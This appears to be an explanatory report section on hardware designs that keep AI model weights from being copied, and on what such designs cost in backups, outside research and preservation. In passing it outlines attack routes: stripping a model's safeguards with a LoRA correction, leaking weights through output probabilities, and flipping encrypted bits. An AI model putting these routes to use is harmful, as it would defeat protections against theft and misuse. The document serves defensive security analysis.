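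The attack requires physical access to the server, so a remote hacker cannot use it. It poses little risk to a developer that runs its model in its own guarded building, but a developer that puts a closed model on a customer's premises gives the customer the access the attack requires. Chuang and colleagues describe two precautions that users of protected areas have begun to adopt: checking that a machine is in a trustworthy data centre, or sending secrets only to individual processors known to be in safe places. Either precaution would tie a model to particular sites as well as to a type of chip.

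### The secure weight module

Confidential computing adds protection to a general-purpose computer. Its security depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a separate sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations with them. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in similar devices, which use the keys on request but never release them.

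The proposed module would work as follows:

1. The module proves to the developer that it is genuine, and the developer loads the weights into a store that accepts data only once.
2. A request arrives through a narrow interface that accepts questions and returns answers. The module has no operating system and no command for reading the store.
3. Fixed circuits carry the weights to the calculating part of the chip. The requests, intermediate results and answers have a separate memory, and no path leads from the weights into it.
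4. An independent monitor checks that the chip performs only permitted operations.
5. If someone opens or probes the casing, the module erases its secrets.

A thief who controlled the whole data centre could then use the model but not copy it. Because the device is simpler than an ordinary graphics chip, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that parts of it are secure. Governments could also use such modules to check each other's promises about which models they run and who has access.

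The model's answers would still carry information out of the module. This is less of a problem for a bank's device, because a well-designed signature reveals practically nothing about the key. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. A model with 1 trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits, so even in the worst case, extracting them all through the text would take nearly 1 trillion tokens. If the interface also returned a 16-bit probability for every token in the vocabulary, each step could release 1.6 million bits, and 10 million tokens would be enough. This is why *AI Security Priorities* suggests returning only the most likely tokens, adding a little noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions.

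These limits do not prevent distillation, which can work with far less text. *AI Security Priorities* calls this an open problem for many uses of the module.

Nobody has built a secure weight module for large models, and the proposal's suggested limit of a 10% loss of speed is only a target. Leading firms estimate that protection against physical tampering by the most capable states would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years away. The module would have to hold one or more powerful AI chips. Mistral's quantised Large 4 needs four, and the connections between them would need the same protection as the chips. If the developer can load the store only once, each new version of the model will need new modules.

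### Weights that work on only one chip

Phones, cars and robots need a cheaper solution, and their owners can take their time opening them up. In many of these devices, the main processor and the AI circuits share a single memory. In *TESSERA*, Naskar (2026) loaded three small models onto an Nvidia board of this kind and read every weight out of the shared memory, using only administrator rights and no security flaw.

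Tessera is a design for a chip that would keep the weights encrypted in the shared memory. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key. The developer encrypts the weights with a second key, then locks that key so that only one chip, running one approved app, can unlock it. Someone who copies both the weights and the locked key to another device cannot use either. The developer can move the model to a replacement device by locking the key again for the new chip.

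Decryption can add little delay, because the chip can prepare for it while it waits for the data. The chip combines the key with the memory address to calculate a mask, a string of bits that turns the encrypted data back into weights. On the slowest of three machines that Naskar tested, calculating the mask took 16.8 nanoseconds and fetching the data took 43.2. A chip that waited for the data before starting to decrypt would run at 43.2 / (43.2 + 16.8), or 72%, of full memory speed. If the two jobs overlap, only combining the mask with the data adds delay, and the projected speed is about 98.4%.

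The 1.6% overhead is therefore a projection, based on timings measured on ordinary processors because nobody has made the chip. The design also encrypts the weights but does not check whether they have been altered. An attacker who can write to the memory could flip bits in the encrypted weights, which flips the same bits in the decrypted ones, and the chip would not detect the change. Naskar considers this the most important gap to close before anyone uses the design.

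Tiny manufacturing differences between chips of the same design can also identify a chip, without a stored key. When the power comes on, for example, some memory cells tend to settle at 0 and others at 1, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. Engineers call a circuit that uses such differences a physical unclonable function. The chip can work out its key from the pattern whenever it needs it, so a thief who examines the chip with the power off finds no stored key.

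Lin and colleagues describe combining such a fingerprint with chips that calculate in the memory cells that store the weights. A simplified example uses four rounded weights from PyTorch's small network: 2, 7, 0 and −7. If the intended chip's fingerprint gives 3, −5, 6 and 1, the developer adds these numbers to the weights and stores 5, 2, 6 and −6. The intended chip subtracts its fingerprint and recovers the weights. A chip whose fingerprint gives −2, 4, 1 and −3 gets 7, −2, 5 and −3 instead, so the model produces nonsense.

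The developer has to prepare a different file for every chip, which is manageable for a hundred chips but a nuisance for a million phones. Fingerprints also shift slightly with temperature and age, so the chip needs a way to correct errors. If the chip breaks, its file becomes useless. Lin and colleagues devote only a few sentences to the idea and report no experiments, so its overhead for a large language model is unknown.

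### Models built into a chip

The Canadian company Taalas builds a model's weights into the chip's wiring. An ordinary AI chip spends much of its time and energy fetching weights from memory, and Taalas' design avoids most of that. In *The Model is The Computer*, Taalas promises to turn any AI model into custom silicon.

Taalas's first chip, HC1, runs Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and produces nearly 17,000 tokens per second. Taalas quotes that speed for each user, according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. The company also says HC1 is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 and uses a tenth of the power, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). If that comparison is also per user, it overstates HC1's advantage, because a graphics chip can serve many users at once.

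To make such a chip, Taalas first rounds the model's weights. Willison (2026) quotes the company describing the built-in Llama as "aggressively quantized", with 3-bit and 6-bit weights. The rounded weights determine the pattern of two of the chip's more than 100 layers, and the other layers are the same for every model. Taalas says it takes about two months to get a new design ready for the factory, which then still has to make the chips.

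The chip runs only that model, but it allows some adjustment. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), users can change how much text the model considers at once and add a small LoRA correction to its weights.

HC1 is a technology demonstrator, and the model in it dates from July 2024. The next chip, HC2, is meant for models with about 20 billion weights, so a model with 1 trillion weights would need about 50 chips, each with its own pattern. The approach is therefore better suited to small models that people use heavily for a long time than to the largest ones, which developers replace every few months.

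The chip maker AMD has invested in the technology anyway. It completed its purchase of Taalas on 17 November 2026 for about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). AMD wants faster and more efficient chips for running models, and protection against theft is at most a side effect.

Lin and colleagues see that side effect as a physical barrier, because the model becomes inseparable from the hardware. Nobody can send a chip over the internet, and a thief who steals one chip has only one copy of the model, which can't be duplicated like a file. But the chip's design files contain the weights, so a developer that wanted to keep a model secret would have to trust the design company and the factory. A well-equipped laboratory might also be able to read the weights from the chip's layers under a microscope.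 These risks have no practical effect so far, because anyone can download Llama 3.1.

Safeguards can be removed even when a model's weights are built into the chip. With a public model such as Llama, someone could use an ordinary computer to train a LoRA correction that removes the safeguards, then load it onto the chip. This would be harder with a secret model, because the attacker would have no weights to train against. The manufacturer could block all LoRA corrections, but then nobody could fix a flaw in the model without replacing the chip.

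A chip recall would resemble a car recall. The manufacturer knows how many chips it made and who bought them, so it could try to get them back. It could not switch off chips that stayed in use, whereas a developer using confidential computing can withhold the key.

### The copies that stay readable

All four designs start from weights that somebody can read. Training changes every weight at every step, and the developer has to save checkpoints. *AI Security Priorities* observes that work on confidential computing has focused on running finished models, although training systems hold equally sensitive material. A thief may find a late checkpoint easier to steal than the finished model.

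After training, the developer still needs a master copy to make quantised versions, train the next version, load new modules and prepare files for replacement chips. The developer can encrypt this copy and store it offline, but must then back up the key too, and anyone with access to both the copy and the key can decrypt the model.

The designs can still greatly reduce the number of places that need guarding. Suppose a company runs a model on 1,000 servers and keeps three master copies. If the model isn't tied to its hardware, a thief can try to steal it from any of 1,003 places. If the servers' protection worked perfectly, the thief could only target the three masters. The company could keep those offline in locked rooms that two people must be present to open, which would be impossible for servers running a public service. However, an insider with access to a master would be as dangerous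 as before.

None of this protects weights that are already public, because anyone who wants the model can download it instead of attacking a protected chip that contains it.

### What portability is good for

People also rely on models being portable, for example to make backups, and each design takes some of those uses away. A fire or a failed chip does little harm if the same file exists elsewhere. With confidential computing, the developer can back up the encrypted file and the key separately. With a sealed module or a chip fingerprint, the developer needs the master copy, and the user of a model built into a chip needs a spare chip.

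Researchers depend on portable models to check each other's work. For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues made 7,560 attempts to alter models, so they needed copies they could damage and restore. Gao and colleagues needed genuine copies of Llama to find out whether companies were serving it faithfully. The most reliable tests of whether one model descends from another also need copies, because they compare the models' weights.

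Outside testers could still query a model in a sealed module, but they could not retrain it or look inside it. With confidential computing, the developer could approve a tester's program, let it examine the weights inside the protected area and release only the results. The developer would have to check that the results did not reveal the weights, and the tester would still need the developer's permission. Someone who has downloaded a model can study it without permission and publish findings that the developer dislikes.

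Building a model into a chip helps research because nobody can quietly replace the weights. An experiment on the same chip ten years later would use exactly the same model, unless someone had added a correction. Users of a remote service cannot be sure that the model has stayed the same.

Running a model privately is compatible with most of the designs, although the owner's independence varies:

| Design | Can the user run it on their own premises? | Who can stop them? |
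|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model file | Yes | Nobody, once they have the file |
| Confidential computing | Yes, even with a closed model | The developer, by withholding the key |
| Secure weight module | Yes, if the developer supplies modules | Probably the developer, depending on who controls the module's keys |
| Chip fingerprint | Yes, on the intended chip | Nobody while the chip works, but only the developer can replace it |
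| Weights built into a chip | Yes, without a network connection | Nobody while the chip works |

The power to stop a user helps a developer worried about misuse, but it is a risk for a hospital or a newspaper because the developer might go bankrupt, raise its prices or receive a government order. In June 2026, such an order cut off Anthropic's customers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight. Customers running the same models on their own protected servers could also have lost them the next time the servers had to request a key.

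Portability also makes it possible to preserve retired models. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping a file for decades mostly means copying it to new disks from time to time, which is easier than keeping a device working. Suppose a retired model survived only in ten sealed modules, each with an independent 5% chance of failing in any year. After 50 years, each module would have about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of still working, and the chance that all ten had failed would be about 45%.

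A developer that wants to keep its old models therefore has to keep a portable copy of each, even if every customer used a sealed one. That copy has to stay secure for as long as it exists, because people may still be able to misuse the model after it has lost its commercial value.
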